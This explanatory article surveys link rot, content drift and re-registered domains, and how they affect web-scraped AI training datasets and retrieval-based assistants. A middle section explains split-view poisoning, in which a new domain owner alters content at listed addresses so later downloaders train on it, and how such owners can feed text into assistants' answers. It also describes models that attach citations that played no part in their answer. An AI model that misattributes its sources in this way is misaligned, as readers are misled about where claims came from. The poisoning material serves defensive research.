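# Link rot, changed pages and re-registered domains as risks to AI training data and retrieval

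## How datasets and AI assistants depend on web addresses

Link rot is the gradual loss of the pages that web addresses once led to. It leaves scholars with footnotes that nobody can check, and AI developers have the same problem on a larger scale. They train models on text and images from the web, often downloaded from long lists of addresses, and their assistants look up web pages while answering and cite them by address. All of these uses rely on an address still leading to what someone else found there earlier. But the page may have changed or disappeared since then, or the domain may have a new owner who can put anything there.

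### An address is a place, and somebody rents it

A web address, or URL (uniform resource locator), specifies where a browser should send a request, but not what will come back. *Uniform Resource Identifier (URI)* (Berners-Lee, Fielding and Masinter, 2005), the internet standard for the syntax of web addresses, calls such references "late-binding", meaning that the result of a request generally depends on when it is made. The standard leaves any promise of permanence to whoever controls the address. One of its examples of what an address can identify is today's weather report for Los Angeles, which ought to change every day while its address stays the same.

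A web address consists of a domain name, which identifies the site, and a path, which identifies a page or file within it. Whoever holds the domain name controls the address. A registrant pays a registrar, a company that sells registrations, for a term of typically one to ten years and must renew before it runs out (ICANN, *Renewing Domain Names*, 2018). The registrant never owns the name outright, and Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, describe the arrangement as a lease. If the registrant doesn't renew, anyone may register the name after some grace periods. ICANN, which coordinates domain names worldwide, has no authority to return a lost name. The new registrant decides what every address under that name returns, including addresses created by previous registrants.

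### The life of one page

Suppose a small ferry company puts up a web page in 2019 with a photograph of its red ferry and a timetable showing that the last boat leaves at 18:40. A travel blogger links to the page. At this point, the link works as the blogger intended.

In 2021 the company buys a white boat and cuts its evening sailing. It updates the page to show the last boat leaving at 17:15 and replaces the old photograph with a new one under the same file name. The link still works, but the page no longer matches what the blogger wrote. This is content drift, when the content at a working address has changed since someone cited or collected it. The company is right to update the page, because an outdated timetable would mislead passengers.

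In 2023 the company redesigns its website and deletes the page. The server now returns the error "404 Not Found". This is link rot, which means that an address no longer returns the page it once did. Link rot also occurs when the server itself disappears. In *The Digital Scholar*, Klein and Van de Sompel (2015) use "reference rot", a term they introduced, for both link rot and content drift. The company still holds the domain, so it could restore the page. If a web archive saved the page in 2019, the blogger's readers can read that copy instead. An archived copy captured at a stated time is called a memento.

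A server's response doesn't always distinguish a dead page from a changed one. Every response carries a status code, and 200 means success. When an article is gone, some servers send a 200 with a page saying so (a "soft 404"), or redirect the visitor to the homepage. Zhang (2026), in *When 200 OK Is Not an Answer*, adds that a 200 can also come with other substitutes, including block pages, checks that the visitor is human, and placeholders on parked domains. *SemLink* (2026) classifies soft 404s and parked pages as drift because the request technically succeeds, although a reader looking for the original content would consider them dead. With a block page, the original may still be intact. Counts of dead links therefore depend on whether they are based on status codes or page content.

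In 2024 the company closes and does not renew its registration. Its domain is now a lapsed domain, which means others can register it now or will soon be able to. A visitor notices little, since requests for the page were already failing. But while the company held the name, nobody else could put anything at the dead address, whereas anyone who pays the registration fee can do so once the name becomes available.

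In 2025 a stranger registers the name, which makes it a re-registered domain. The old address starts to return pages again, such as advertisements or a page about gambling. A link checker that reads only status codes will list the blogger's link as healthy. *Is This a Good Title?* (2010) gives a real case, the address of the Hypertext 2006 conference, which later showed unrelated content. The stranger also acquires residual trust, meaning the traffic, links and reputation that a domain keeps after its owner has changed, so the blogger's readers still arrive. Carlini and colleagues recount that other buyers have taken over the domains of defunct banks, and domains from which other websites loaded code, to steal data or spread malicious software.

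Finally, suppose that in 2026 the stranger copies the 2019 timetable from a web archive and adds a form that takes card payments for a ferry that no longer sails. This is the first time anyone uses the domain to deceive people.

### Two ways to publish a dataset

A compiler who gathers training material from the web can publish either the content itself or a list of URLs with labels or captions, leaving users to download the content. Carlini and colleagues write a URL-list dataset as a set of N pairs (url, c), where c is the label or caption. The set does not include the content the compiler saw at some time t. LAION-5B, for example, lists five billion image addresses with captions. Its images would fill several hundred terabytes. Besides storage, privacy and copyright are reasons to leave content out.

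A URL list can stay fixed for years while the content at those URLs changes. If a list pairs the ferry photograph's URL with the caption "red ferry at the quay", whoever holds the domain cannot change the caption but can decide which picture a downloader receives with it.

A snapshot dataset stores the collected content itself. Examples include the releases of Common Crawl, a large public archive of crawled web pages, and Wikipedia's periodic dumps. Everyone who downloads a given release gets the same text, even if the original pages later change or disappear. However, the release also keeps any bad content that was on a page when it was captured. If a vandal edits a Wikipedia article just before the dump reaches it, the vandalism stays in that release even after editors revert it on the site.

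A compiler can make a URL list behave more like a snapshot by publishing a cryptographic hash beside each address. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, and it changes if any byte of the file changes. A downloader can therefore reject a file that differs from the one the compiler saw. The check is overly strict because it also rejects a photograph that a site has only resized.

### How an assistant gets from a page to a citation

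An assistant with web access works by retrieval-augmented generation (RAG): the model answers from documents that the system fetches at the time of the question. A traveller asks when the last ferry leaves, and the system goes through roughly these steps:

1. **Search index.** The model sends queries to an index that crawlers built earlier. In the version that AWS's *Web Search* documents (AWS is Amazon's cloud-computing arm), each result comes back as a title, an address and a snippet of text.
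2. **Fetch.** If the snippet is too little, the system retrieves the content of the page.
3. **Passage.** The system picks out the part that bears on the question. The search tool of OpenAI has separate actions for opening a page and for searching within it.
4. **Answer.** The model writes a reply with the retrieved text in front of it.
5. **Citation.** The system attaches an address to the stretch of the answer that the source is meant to support.

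When an AI assistant "fetches" a web page, it often reads a stored copy instead of the live page. AWS serves pages by default from a stored snapshot of the web. Google's *URL context* describes a tool that tries an internal cache first and fetches the live page only if the cache has no copy, and Google Cloud's *URL context* warns that some of the information may be stale. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* carries a similar warning, though that tool records the time of retrieval for the developer. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (Chen, Canini and colleagues, 2026) compares these systems to a shared cache. The system fetches a page for one user, rewrites it into a form the model can read, and may then answer other users from the stored copy without showing how old it is.

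An assistant's citation can misrepresent where its answer came from even if no page has changed. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) sets three conditions for a faithful citation: the system retrieved the document, the document supports the statement, and the document causally affected the statement. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) describes models that fail the third condition because they write the answer first and then attach whichever passage looks close enough. A model that learned "18:40" in training could do this with the ferry page, and the reader would see a correct citation to a source that played no part in the answer.

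Models also produce web addresses from memory. When one of these addresses fails, a web archive can help show whether it ever existed. The URL is stale if the archive has a copy, and hallucinated if it has none. A hallucinated URL probably never existed, but this isn't certain because archives do not hold every page.

### Six moments at which the same address may differ

Different parties request the same address at different times. OpenAI runs one crawler for training data and another for its search results, though it may use a single crawl for both purposes if a site allows both crawlers. Its products also open pages when a user's request calls for it. *Do AI Assistants Fetch Empty Pages More?* (2026) likewise separates index crawls, fetches by assistants and visits from readers who follow an assistant's link. Including the stages of dataset building, there are six moments that matter,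 and the ferry address could return something different at nearly every one.

| Moment | Who opens the address | What comes back in the ferry example |
|---|---|---|
| Collected | The dataset compiler's crawler | 2019: the red ferry, last boat 18:40 |
| Labelled | An annotator, or a program that takes the caption from the page | 2019: the red ferry; by 2021, the white one |
| Downloaded for training | Each user of the URL list | 2025: an advertisement chosen by the new owner |
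| Indexed for search | A search crawler | 2021: last boat 17:15 |
| Fetched for an answer | The assistant | 2023: an error, or a stored copy with 17:15 |
| Clicked | The reader | 2026: the copied timetable with a payment form |

Provenance, the record of where a piece of data came from, is harder to verify when the content at an address has changed since it was collected. Someone who wants to know who took the ferry photograph, or on what terms the company offered it, needs the page as it stood in 2019. Snapshot datasets have the same problem. They preserve the text they captured, but its address can stop working like any other, and a checker then loses the surrounding site that would have shown who wrote the text.

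Citation faithfulness depends on the three later moments. A system might take "17:15" from an old snippet in its index and cite a page that gives another time by the time of the fetch. The claim then did not come from the page as cited. If the page changes between the fetch and the click, the answer may have been faithful to the copy that the system read, but the reader gets only the address and judges the answer by whatever is there now. The reader may therefore reject an honest citation or accept a careless one.

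An attacker can use the time between collection or labelling and the download for training to poison the data, which means placing altered examples in it to change how a model behaves. Carlini and colleagues, who also measured how exposed ten datasets were, use the term split-view poisoning for changing what an address returns after a dataset was compiled, so that later downloaders get different content from the compiler. The attacker has to make the change before a user downloads the page and keep it in place until then. An attacker who holds the domain doesn't need to know when that will be, because every later download will collect the altered file. Pages also change without any attacker, which can leave a picture of a white boat with a caption about a red one. Such a mismatch is noise in the data, and it counts as poisoning only if someone chose the replacement for its effect on the model.

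Retrieval gives a domain's new owner a more direct way to affect an assistant's answers than poisoning training data. If the owner changes a page before a search crawler indexes it or an assistant fetches it, the altered text can go straight into an answer.

### From dead addresses to deception

The later states of the ferry page correspond to four groups of addresses, each contained in the one before: dead addresses, dead addresses on lapsed domains, those whose domains someone has registered again, and those that the new owner uses to deceive. A figure for one group is therefore at most an upper limit for the next. A high rate of dead links does not show that many domains are up for sale, because a site can delete thousands of pages and keep renewing its domain for decades.

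"Dead" here means that the original page is gone. Its address may well work again once the domain has a new owner, so a survey of failing links would miss the links furthest along the sequence.

Each step also calls for a different test. A request to the server can show that a page is gone. Whether the domain has lapsed depends on its registration, which researchers often check indirectly. Carlini and colleagues count a domain as "expired" when the Domain Name System, the directory that connects names to servers, has no record of it, and as "buyable" only if at least one registrar also lists it for sale. Confirming that a domain has been re-registered requires the history of the name. Identifying deception requires looking at what the new owner has put there and judging why, which is hard to automate.

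An attacker can also deceive by breaking into a live website and altering its pages while the rightful owner still pays for the domain.

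## Surveys of dead links and changed pages

Published figures for dead links range from about 5% to about 65%. Much of that spread comes from researchers' choices about method, such as where to get the addresses and which server responses to count as a working link. Figures for changed pages vary even more, from 6% to 76%, because researchers disagree about how much a page has to change to count as changed.

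### How many addresses have stopped working

*When Online Content Disappears* (Chapekis, Bestvater and colleagues, 2024), a study by the US-based Pew Research Center, sampled about 91,000 pages from Common Crawl for each year from 2013 to 2023, just under a million in all. When the researchers tried to open them in October and November 2023, a quarter no longer worked. The share was 38% for pages from 2013 and 8% for pages that Common Crawl had visited earlier in 2023.

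Garg, Alam and colleagues (2024), in *Some URLs Are Immortal, Most Are Ephemeral*, report a much higher failure rate in preliminary results. They took 27.3 million addresses from the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's collection of page captures, aiming for about a million first captured in each year from 1996 to 2021. When they requested the addresses in 2023, 64.7% failed. Their sample reaches further back than Pew's, but that can't explain the whole difference, because about 60% of the addresses first captured between 2012 and 2021 were dead, compared with 38% of Pew's oldest pages.

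Part of the reason is probably that the teams began tracking pages at different ages. A page that Common Crawl visited in 2013 might have been online since 2003, and would then have already outlasted many others. Garg and colleagues followed each address from its first capture, which is closer to when the page went online, so their sample includes many pages that disappeared within months. A third approach is to count links instead of pages. *At Least 66.5% of Links to Sites in the Last 9 Years* (Stox, 2024), a study by the search-marketing company Ahrefs, examined links to about two million websites since 2013 and found that two thirds had rotted. One missing page can add many dead links to such a count.

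Other surveys start from documents that cite the web. *The Paper of Record Meets an Ephemeral Web* (Zittrain, Bowers and Stanton, 2021) examined nearly 2.3 million external links in New York Times articles from 1996 to mid-2019. It tested only "deep" links, which lead to a specific page instead of a homepage and made up 72% of the total. A quarter of these were dead, including 6% of links from 2018, 43% from 2008 and 72% from 1998. In the Sports section, 36% of links had rotted, against 13% in The Upshot, a data-journalism section. This gap partly reflects age rather than care, because the average Sports link was more than twice as old.

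The largest survey of science articles is *Scholarly Context Not Found*, by Klein, Van de Sompel and colleagues (2014). They collected articles from 1997 to 2012 from the preprint server arXiv, the publisher Elsevier and the biomedical archive PubMed Central. Of these, 392,939 articles contained more than a million references to the general web, meaning project sites, blogs, software pages and anything else that isn't a journal article. They found that 13% to 22% of references less than two years old were dead.

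A survey's figure also depends on whether it counts dead links or documents with at least one, since a document with many links is counted if any of them is dead. Chapekis and colleagues found that 11% of the reference links on English Wikipedia were dead, but 54% of the articles had at least one dead reference. On news sites the corresponding figures were 5% and 23%.

### Which failures count as death

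The surveys all count a 404 error as a dead link, but they classify several other responses differently, so the same address could be dead in one survey and alive in another.

| Server's response | Zittrain and colleagues | Chapekis and colleagues | Garg and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 404 Not Found | dead | dead | dead |
| 403 Forbidden | dead | working | dead |
| Server found, but no answer in time | dead | working | dead |
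| 200 with an error message on the page (soft 404) | working | working | working |

A 403 error often means that a site blocked a robot but would have let a person in. Chapekis and colleagues therefore counted a page as dead only if its domain had no entry in the Domain Name System (DNS) or the server returned one of nine error codes other than 403. They call this the most conservative estimate possible. They also repeated their checks over several weeks because some failures are temporary.

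The choice now makes a large difference. In October 2026 Zhang requested 7,293 pages with a simple program of the kind that link checkers use, and 21.5% of the requests were refused (401, 403 or 429). For 43.5% of those refusals, a full browser got a 200 from the same address. A survey that treats refusals as dead links would therefore count as dead many pages that a reader could still open. The share depends heavily on the sites involved, and was 25.7% among the sources cited in ExpertQA, a dataset of expert-checked claims, and 5.9% among pages that site owners had listed for AI models to read.

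Soft 404s, in contrast, cause surveys to undercount dead links, because the site returns a success code for a missing page. The standard test is to ask the same site for an address that almost certainly doesn't exist, such as a random string of letters and digits. If the site returns a 200 for that too, its success codes are poor evidence that a page exists. Zhang tried this with 16-character strings, and 13.1% of the sites that answered returned a 200. In 28 of 172 such responses, the site had served its homepage or a listing instead of an error, so the response looked like ordinary content. An earlier study by Bar-Yossef and colleagues, which Zhang cites, found that about 29% of the dead links in its sample were soft 404s.

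Redirects cause a similar problem. In June 2023, 40% of the addresses in the Old Dominion sample redirected to another address. Garg and colleagues traced 9.5 million of them to an end point. About 6 million involved only routine changes, such as a move from "http" to "https", but 3.5 million led somewhere else, often to the site's homepage. Several hundred addresses, spread over 82 domains, led to the same Rick Astley music video, a long-running internet prank. A rule that checks only whether the final response was a success counts each of those as alive. The record of the poster version of *Some URLs Are Immortal, Most Are Ephemeral* (2024) mentions a preliminary analysis in which soft 404s didn't inflate the results, but the longer account from the same month describes the count of soft 404s and parked pages as unfinished.

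### Deciding whether a page has changed

To measure content drift, a researcher needs to know what a page contained when an author cited it. In *Scholarly Context Adrift*, Jones, Van de Sompel and colleagues (2016) took the same million references that Klein and colleagues had collected and searched 19 web archives for the last capture of each page before the citing article's publication and the first capture after it. If the two captures had identical text on four measures of similarity, the citing author had very likely seen that text. This left 313,591 references with a reliable record of the cited text.

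In August 2015 they compared these captures with the live web. About a fifth of the addresses returned nothing. Of the 241,091 that still gave usable text, 184,065 (76%) had changed. The articles were about three to eighteen years old, but even in those from 2012, only about a quarter of the references were unchanged three years later. Pages that change every week would seldom have produced two identical captures, so the 76% describes pages that change less often.

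How alarming that is depends on the measures. Jones and colleagues illustrate them with three short sentences, scored from 0 (least similar) to 100 (most similar):

| Measure | What it compares | "birds eat cats" and "cats eat birds" | "birds eat cats" and "birds eat cake" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simhash | 64-bit fingerprints of the texts | 67.2 | 73.4 |
| Jaccard | characters in both texts, divided by characters in either | 100 | 90.9 |
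| Sørensen–Dice | twice the shared characters, divided by the sum of both sets | 100 | 95.2 |
| Cosine | the important words | 100 | 50.3 |
| Average | | 91.8 | 77.5 |

The phrase "birds eat cats" contains ten different characters, counting the space, and "birds eat cake" contains the same ten plus a k. Their Jaccard score is therefore 10/11, or 90.9%, and their Sørensen–Dice score is 20/21, or 95.2%. Neither measure accounts for order, so swapping "birds" and "cats" in the first phrase would not change either score.

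Jones and colleagues count a page as unchanged only if it scores 100 on all four measures, so even a new copyright year in the footer makes it fail. They also report results for a looser standard, an average score above 80. Roughly 60% of the references in 2012 articles from Elsevier and PubMed Central still met that standard in 2015, as did about 70% of those from arXiv. The looser standard is rather generous, because two long English pages on unrelated subjects use almost the same set of characters. Two of the four measures would therefore score them close to 100, and they would need an average of only about 60 on the other two to pass. The ferry company's change from 18:40 to 17:15 fails the strict test but would almost certainly pass the loose one, even though the time is what a passenger needs from the page.

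Human readers can answer the more useful question of whether a page still contains what the citing author wanted from it. Zittrain and colleagues had reviewers check 4,500 working links from the New York Times, and the reviewers judged that 13% had drifted. The share rose with age, from 4% of working links in 2019 articles to about 25% in 2009 articles. One 2008 article linked to the page of a New York City Council member, and the same address now belongs to whoever holds the seat. If 25% of deep links are dead and 13% of the rest have drifted, about 35% no longer lead to what the reporter saw. The problem may be worse in doctoral theses. *Examining persistence of European open repository infrastructure and its diffusion* (2026) cites a study in which Massicotte and Botter found that 23% of references in one university's theses were dead and about half had drifted.

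Failed fetches can also be mistaken for drift. Zhang checked 6,156 pairs of a claim and its cited source from ExpertQA. When Zhang treated every HTTP 200 response as the page's content, 21.9% of the sources seemed to have drifted silently. The rate fell to 5.8% once Zhang separated out responses that did not contain the page, such as bot checks, error messages and page frames whose text loads only in a browser. An automated survey that skips this step could overstate drift nearly fourfold, and readers could not detect the error from the final percentage.

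### How much of the dead web survives in archives

A dead page may still exist as an archived copy, or memento. In April 2026 the Internet Archive's *Gone but Not Forgotten* reported on Wayback Machine copies of the 5.4 million addresses from Pew's study, including the links from news, government and Wikipedia pages. About 26% of all the addresses were dead; 16% were dead but had a copy, and 10% were dead and had none. Another 18% still worked but had no copy, so they would disappear entirely if their sites went down.

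These percentages are shares of all the addresses in the sample, not just the dead ones. Of the general web pages from 2013, 38% were dead and about 15% were dead but archived, so the archive had saved roughly two in five of the dead pages. The Internet Archive explains that it has been adding recent Common Crawl data to the Wayback Machine, and Pew took its sample from Common Crawl, which helps explain why coverage of pages from the last three years looks almost complete. All the dead pages in the Old Dominion study have copies because its sample came from the Wayback Machine. The Internet Archive also rebuilt a sample of New York Times links from 2013, of which 40% were dead and only about 2% were dead with no archived copy. However, it had found the links in archived articles, and the pages they pointed to were more likely to be archived too.

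Jones and colleagues found at least one memento (an archived copy) for about 86% of their references, but they could show for only 30% that a memento matched the page as it stood when the article came out. Many of the remaining references may also have accurate copies, but nobody can confirm it.

The same difficulty affects the best-known result in this literature, that one in five science articles suffers from reference rot. Klein and colleagues counted an article as affected if any of its references to the general web was dead or lacked an archived copy from within 14 days of publication. An article can therefore count as affected even if all its links work. Of the 7,836 arXiv articles from 2004 that cited the general web, for example, 2,281 had a dead link but 4,981 counted as affected, and nearly all of the difference came from missing archived copies. Across the survey, about seven in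 ten articles that cite the general web were affected. The figure of one in five covers all science articles, including the many that cite no web pages. Klein and colleagues extrapolated it from the Elsevier collection to the whole literature for the most recent years in the study.

### Half-lives, and why they mislead

Researchers often summarise these losses as a half-life, the time in which half of a set of pages disappears. If the pages disappear at a constant rate, the share still alive after t years is

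S(t) = 2^(-t/h)

where h is the half-life. With h = 15 years, the set loses about 4.5% of its remaining pages every year. After 10 years 63% survive, after 15 years 50%, and after 30 years 25%. The formula assumes that age makes no difference, so a page that has lasted twenty years is exactly as likely to fail next year as one that went up yesterday.

The yearly results from Chapekis and colleagues can be used to test this. Most of their pages came from crawls in March and April, and their checks were about half a year later in the calendar, which gives the approximate ages below. The last column shows the half-life that would fit each row by itself.

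| Year of crawl | Years until the check | Dead if h = 15 | Dead in Pew's sample | Half-life that fits this row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 10.5 | 38% | 38% | 15 years |
| 2017 | 6.5 | 26% | 26% | 15 years |
| 2019 | 4.5 | 19% | 32% | 8 years |
| 2021 | 2.5 | 11% | 22% | 7 years |
| 2023 | 0.5 | 2% | 8% | 4 years |

The fifteen-year figure fits the older pages almost perfectly but fits the newer ones very poorly. Newer pages may disappear faster, and a single round of checks can't rule that out. But a mixture of durable and short-lived pages would produce the same pattern. Suppose that half of a collection consists of homepages with a half-life of nine years and the other half of deep links with a half-life of one year, as Garg and colleagues report. Half of the collection is gone after about two and a half years, but losing half of the remainder takes until year nine, because by then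 almost everything left is a homepage. A constant rate would halve the remainder by year five and leave 8% of the collection alive at year nine, compared with 25% for the mixture.

In an early study, Koehler followed a random set of web addresses and estimated their half-life at about two years, but the losses levelled off once about 67% of the addresses had gone, according to *Investigating the Change of Web Pages' Titles Over Time* (2009).

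Garg and colleagues calculated the Old Dominion half-lives from 7.4 million addresses that were dead by 2023, leaving out those that still worked. An address from 2019 could enter that group only by dying within about four years, so recent addresses will look short-lived regardless of how long such addresses usually last. This weakens the comparison by decade on a poster by Garg and colleagues, which gives half-lives of 15 to 20 years for addresses from the 1990s and between six months and three years for those from 2003 to 2021. Leaving out the survivors also explains how they can report an overall half-life of two years when nearly half of the addresses from 1996 to 2000, many of them homepages, still worked in 2023. If those addresses had a two-year half-life, fewer than one in a thousand would still have worked.

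A single decay rate can fit a more uniform collection better. Zittrain and colleagues found that 6%, 43% and 72% of the deep links in New York Times articles from 2018, 2008 and 1998 were dead. If they checked the links around 2019, a half-life of 12 years predicts 6%, 47% and 70%. But half-lives differ between collections. *The Availability and Persistence of Web References in D-Lib Magazine* gives 10 years for links in a digital-library journal, and 4 and 6 years for two other collections of computing papers. Checking a sample of a URL list is therefore a better way to estimate how much of it is dead than using a half-life from another collection.

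### Why pages die, and who holds the domain

A page can disappear while its owner still pays for the domain. The site returns the same 404 whether the owner deleted the page on purpose or lost it in a redesign. Pew found that 25% of the pages in its sample had gone, with 16 points of that on domains that still worked and 9 on domains that had stopped working. In a check of websites it had archived earlier, the Library of Congress (2013) found that 82% of the sites behind non-working links still existed, although it had excluded more than 1,000 links to sites that had disappeared. Governments and universities rarely lose their domains but often reorganize their sites, and Zittrain and colleagues found higher rates of rot for deep links to .gov and .edu addresses than for other deep links.

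In June 2023, Garg and colleagues got DNS failures for 36% of the domains in their sample. They conclude that those domains no longer exist, but some may still be registered, since an owner can keep renewing a name without using it.

These surveys mostly miss domains that work again under new owners, but the reviewers of the New York Times links found that about 1% of the drifted links (around six links out of 4,500 overall) led to domains that had changed hands. A different site at an old address doesn't prove that the original is gone. The Library of Congress found that 48% of the websites whose links now led to a different site still existed. The New York Times reviewers were looking for missing information, so they would have counted a page as intact if a new owner had restored it word for word.

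## Measurements of lapsed domains and their new owners

Surveys of dead links mostly miss lapsed domains that work again under new owners, so researchers look for these domains in registration records. The records give a name's registration date and sometimes show that it had an earlier owner. Several teams have used them to measure how many lapsed domains get a new owner, how quickly, and what the new owner does with the name.

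### From expiry to release

A generic domain, such as one ending in .com, .net or .org, usually becomes available to new owners 80 days after its registration expires, according to *WHOIS Lost in Translation* (Lauinger, Onarlioglu and colleagues, 2016). ICANN's *Expired Registration Recovery Policy* requires the registrar to remind the owner about a month before expiry, about a week before, and again within five days afterwards. The table applies the 80-day timeline to the ferry company, supposing that its registration expired on 1 March 2024.

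| Phase | Dates | What a visitor gets | Who can take the name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renewal grace period, up to 45 days | 1 March to 15 April | Often the old site at first, then an expiry notice or an error | The company, or a buyer if the registrar sells the name |
| Redemption, 30 days | 15 April to 15 May | An error | Only the company, usually for a higher fee |
| Pending deletion, 5 days | 15 May to 20 May | An error | Nobody |
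| Public release | From 20 May | Whatever the new owner chooses | Anyone |

Registrars have some freedom over how long the first phase lasts. *Echoes of the Past* (Muzammil, Ansari and colleagues, 2026) gives 30 to 45 days as the common range, but ICANN lets a registrar delete a registration at any time after expiry. If the registrar waits more than a week, it must take the site offline for at least the last eight days before deletion. Together with the two later phases, this makes an outage of about six weeks, which gives an attentive owner a last warning. Infoblox, a company that sells DNS security, says it lost one of its own domains after missing a few emails. The new owner wanted $40,000 for it, and Infoblox decided not to pay.

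Some expired domains change hands before the registry deletes them, because many registrars auction their customers' domains during the grace period and keep the proceeds. *Game of Registrars* (Lauinger, Chaabane and colleagues, 2017) describes how GoDaddy raised its renewal fee on the 19th day after expiry and opened an auction on the 26th. The buyer takes over the existing registration with its original creation date, so the public record gives little sign that the domain has a new owner.

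Country domains follow the rules of their national registries. Under Nominet's *New domain expiry process and introduction of drop lists for .UK*, in force since September 2022, a .uk site stops working 30 days after its domain expires. The owner can renew until day 90, and on day 95 the name becomes available at a time Nominet publishes in advance. In Germany, DENIC's *Redemption Grace Period for .de* reserves a deleted name for 30 days for its last holder or someone the holder chooses. If a provider stops managing a .de domain, the registry prevents others from registering it and writes to the owner, according to DENIC's *Information for Domain Holders on the TRANSIT Procedure for .de Domains*. Dutch names spend exactly 40 days in quarantine after cancellation and then go to the first applicant, according to SIDN's *Quarantine period end times to be shown in Whois*. Some other country registries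 offer no recovery period.

### How quickly lapsed names find a taker

Verisign, the registry for .com, deletes expired names one by one in a daily session that starts at 2 p.m. Eastern Time and lasts about an hour. Drop-catch services compete to register the desirable names. A customer places an order in advance, and the service floods the registry with requests around the moment it expects the name to become available.

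Lauinger, Buyukkayhan and colleagues (2018), in *From Deletion to Re-Registration in Zero Seconds*, found that Verisign deletes names roughly in the order in which their records were last updated. They used that order to infer, to the second, when each name became available. Of the 4.6 million .com domains due for deletion over eight weeks in early 2018, about 9.5% were re-registered in the second they became available and 13% within a day. The 2016 study followed .com domains for longer and estimated that around 20% were re-registered within 300 days of expiry.

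Immediate re-registration was less common for .uk names. Nominet's *Drop list update* reports that of 1.77 million .uk names cancelled in 2018, about 13% were registered again within a year, 5% within a day, and only 0.7% at the same timestamp as the cancellation. Nominet was still releasing names at random times then, which probably made it harder to register a name the moment it became available.

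How quickly a buyer re-registers a domain and how much they pay are weak evidence of what they want it for. In a 2017 study, Lauinger and colleagues found that most domains re-registered as soon as they were released showed only advertisements or parking pages. A year later, they checked .com domains with Google's Safe Browsing service at least nine weeks after re-registration. It flagged fewer than 0.5% of those re-registered within a day of deletion, a result they call preliminary.

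The trade in lapsed domains has not slowed. In the first half of 2026, Infoblox counted about 65,000 re-registrations a day, roughly one in five of all new registrations. For .com alone, the share was 24.5%. Infoblox also tried to establish how many of these names went to speculators and how many to people who meant to use them, but gave up because either kind of buyer may leave a domain parked.

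### EchoLoc

The most detailed recent measurement comes from EchoLoc, a system that Muzammil and colleagues at Stony Brook University and Infoblox ran from 11 July to 12 August 2025. Infoblox handles DNS lookups for large organisations, so its logs show which re-registered domains people and devices in those organisations still look up.

EchoLoc detects re-registration through WHOIS, the public record of who registered a domain and when. When a name appears as newly registered, the system searches older records for an earlier creation date, which shows that the name was registered before. Earlier studies mostly compared daily lists of all the names under a domain ending, but many country registries, including those for .uk and .fr, don't publish such lists. The WHOIS method covers more endings, but not all of them, because many country registries don't publish creation dates either.

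The system then keeps only domains that at least one customer has looked up and that Infoblox's threat data doesn't already cover. It visits each site and saves a screenshot and the page's HTML. Since many new owners use the same templates, it groups sites that look alike, judges one randomly chosen member of each group, and applies that verdict to the rest. This cut the workload by 55%, but one wrong verdict can spread to a whole group.

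OpenAI's GPT-4o receives the screenshot and code of each site and returns a threat score from 0 to 10, a confidence score, a one-word category and a short explanation. A random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees, then makes the final decision from GPT-4o's output and features of the page, such as obscured scripts or words like "casino" and "login". Muzammil and colleagues developed this classifier with 2,000 re-registered domains that a security professional had sorted by hand. On test data, 95% of the sites it classified as malicious were malicious (its precision), and it detected 95% of the malicious sites (its recall). Precision was only 84% with GPT-4o's output alone, and recall was only 83% with the page features alone.

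| Group | Domains | Judged malicious |
|---|---|---|
| All registrations in the data | 144.6 million | |
| Re-registrations | 1.5 million | |
| Re-registered names that a customer looked up | about 66,000 | 9,171 (13.9%) |
| – already in Infoblox's threat data | about 43,100 | 5,330 |
| – new to Infoblox | about 22,900 | 3,841 |

The first row of the table implies an oddly high 4.5 million new registrations a day, of which 1% are re-registrations. Infoblox's figures for 2026 imply about 325,000 a day, of which 20% are re-registrations. The daily counts of re-registrations are much closer together, at 46,600 in the EchoLoc study and 65,000 in 2026, so the first row's total of 144.6 million probably includes records that aren't really new, such as renewals. The 20% is therefore the better guide to the share of new registrations that are re-registrations.

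The 13.9% figure covers only names that customers had looked up. Nobody inspected the other 1.47 million, and criminals would presumably start with names that still attract visitors. More than half of all the re-registered names dated from 2023 or later, so many of them had little history to exploit.

The 13.9% share also depends on what counts as "malicious". Of the 3,841 sites that EchoLoc itself found, 3,039 were gambling sites, 312 were adult sites and 308 were scams. The classifier treats gambling as a high-risk category. Some of the gambling sites do deserve the label. For example, a domain that had belonged to a golf club since 1998 now offers an unofficial Android slot-machine app, which reaches phones without any app store's security checks. But a gambling site on a re-registered domain isn't necessarily fraudulent. Without the 3,039 gambling sites, the share falls to 9.3%, which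 still includes any gambling sites among the 5,330 that Infoblox already knew about. Counting gambling sites is also one reason the figure is so far above the 0.5% from 2018, since Google's service looks for malware and phishing and doesn't flag a site just for taking bets.

EchoLoc's errors could make its count of malicious sites too high or too low. When malicious sites are rarer, false alarms make up a larger share of the sites a classifier flags. In the hand-sorted set 26% of the sites were malicious, but EchoLoc flagged only 17% of the new ones. At the same error rates, a precision of 95% would drop to roughly 91%. EchoLoc also failed to capture 12% of the new sites. These seem to have been counted as benign, since the benign and malicious totals add up to every name on the list.

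EchoLoc can't identify the new owner because WHOIS records now hide most registrants' details. Muzammil and colleagues assume that a registration after deletion belongs to somebody new. This is a fair assumption because the previous owner had many chances to renew, although a company that forgot to do so may occasionally buy back its own name. EchoLoc misses changes of owner when domains are auctioned before deletion, because the creation date stays the same. Home users hardly appear in the traffic data because Infoblox's customers are organisations.

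### The visitors who come with a domain

The busiest of the newly found malicious domains was netdna-ssl.com. It used to belong to a content delivery network, a service that stores files for other websites and sends them to those sites' visitors, and many pages loaded stylesheets and scripts from it. The domain lapsed in July 2025, and its new owner redirects requests to a site for unauthorised downloads from a social media platform. Infoblox's logs contain 2.25 million lookups for 15,225 different subdomains from 1,121 organisations, including lookups from before the change of owner.

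A redirect of this kind probably only makes the affected pages look broken. But the domain's owner could serve a script instead, and browsers would normally run it on every page that still requests the file. Muzammil and colleagues report no such attack on netdna-ssl.com. Infoblox describes an attack through a similar domain, which had belonged to a marketing start-up. Large media sites kept requesting files from it for years after it stopped responding, apparently without their operators noticing. In February 2026 a group that Infoblox calls Shady Squirrel registered the domain and began sending those sites' visitors to malware.

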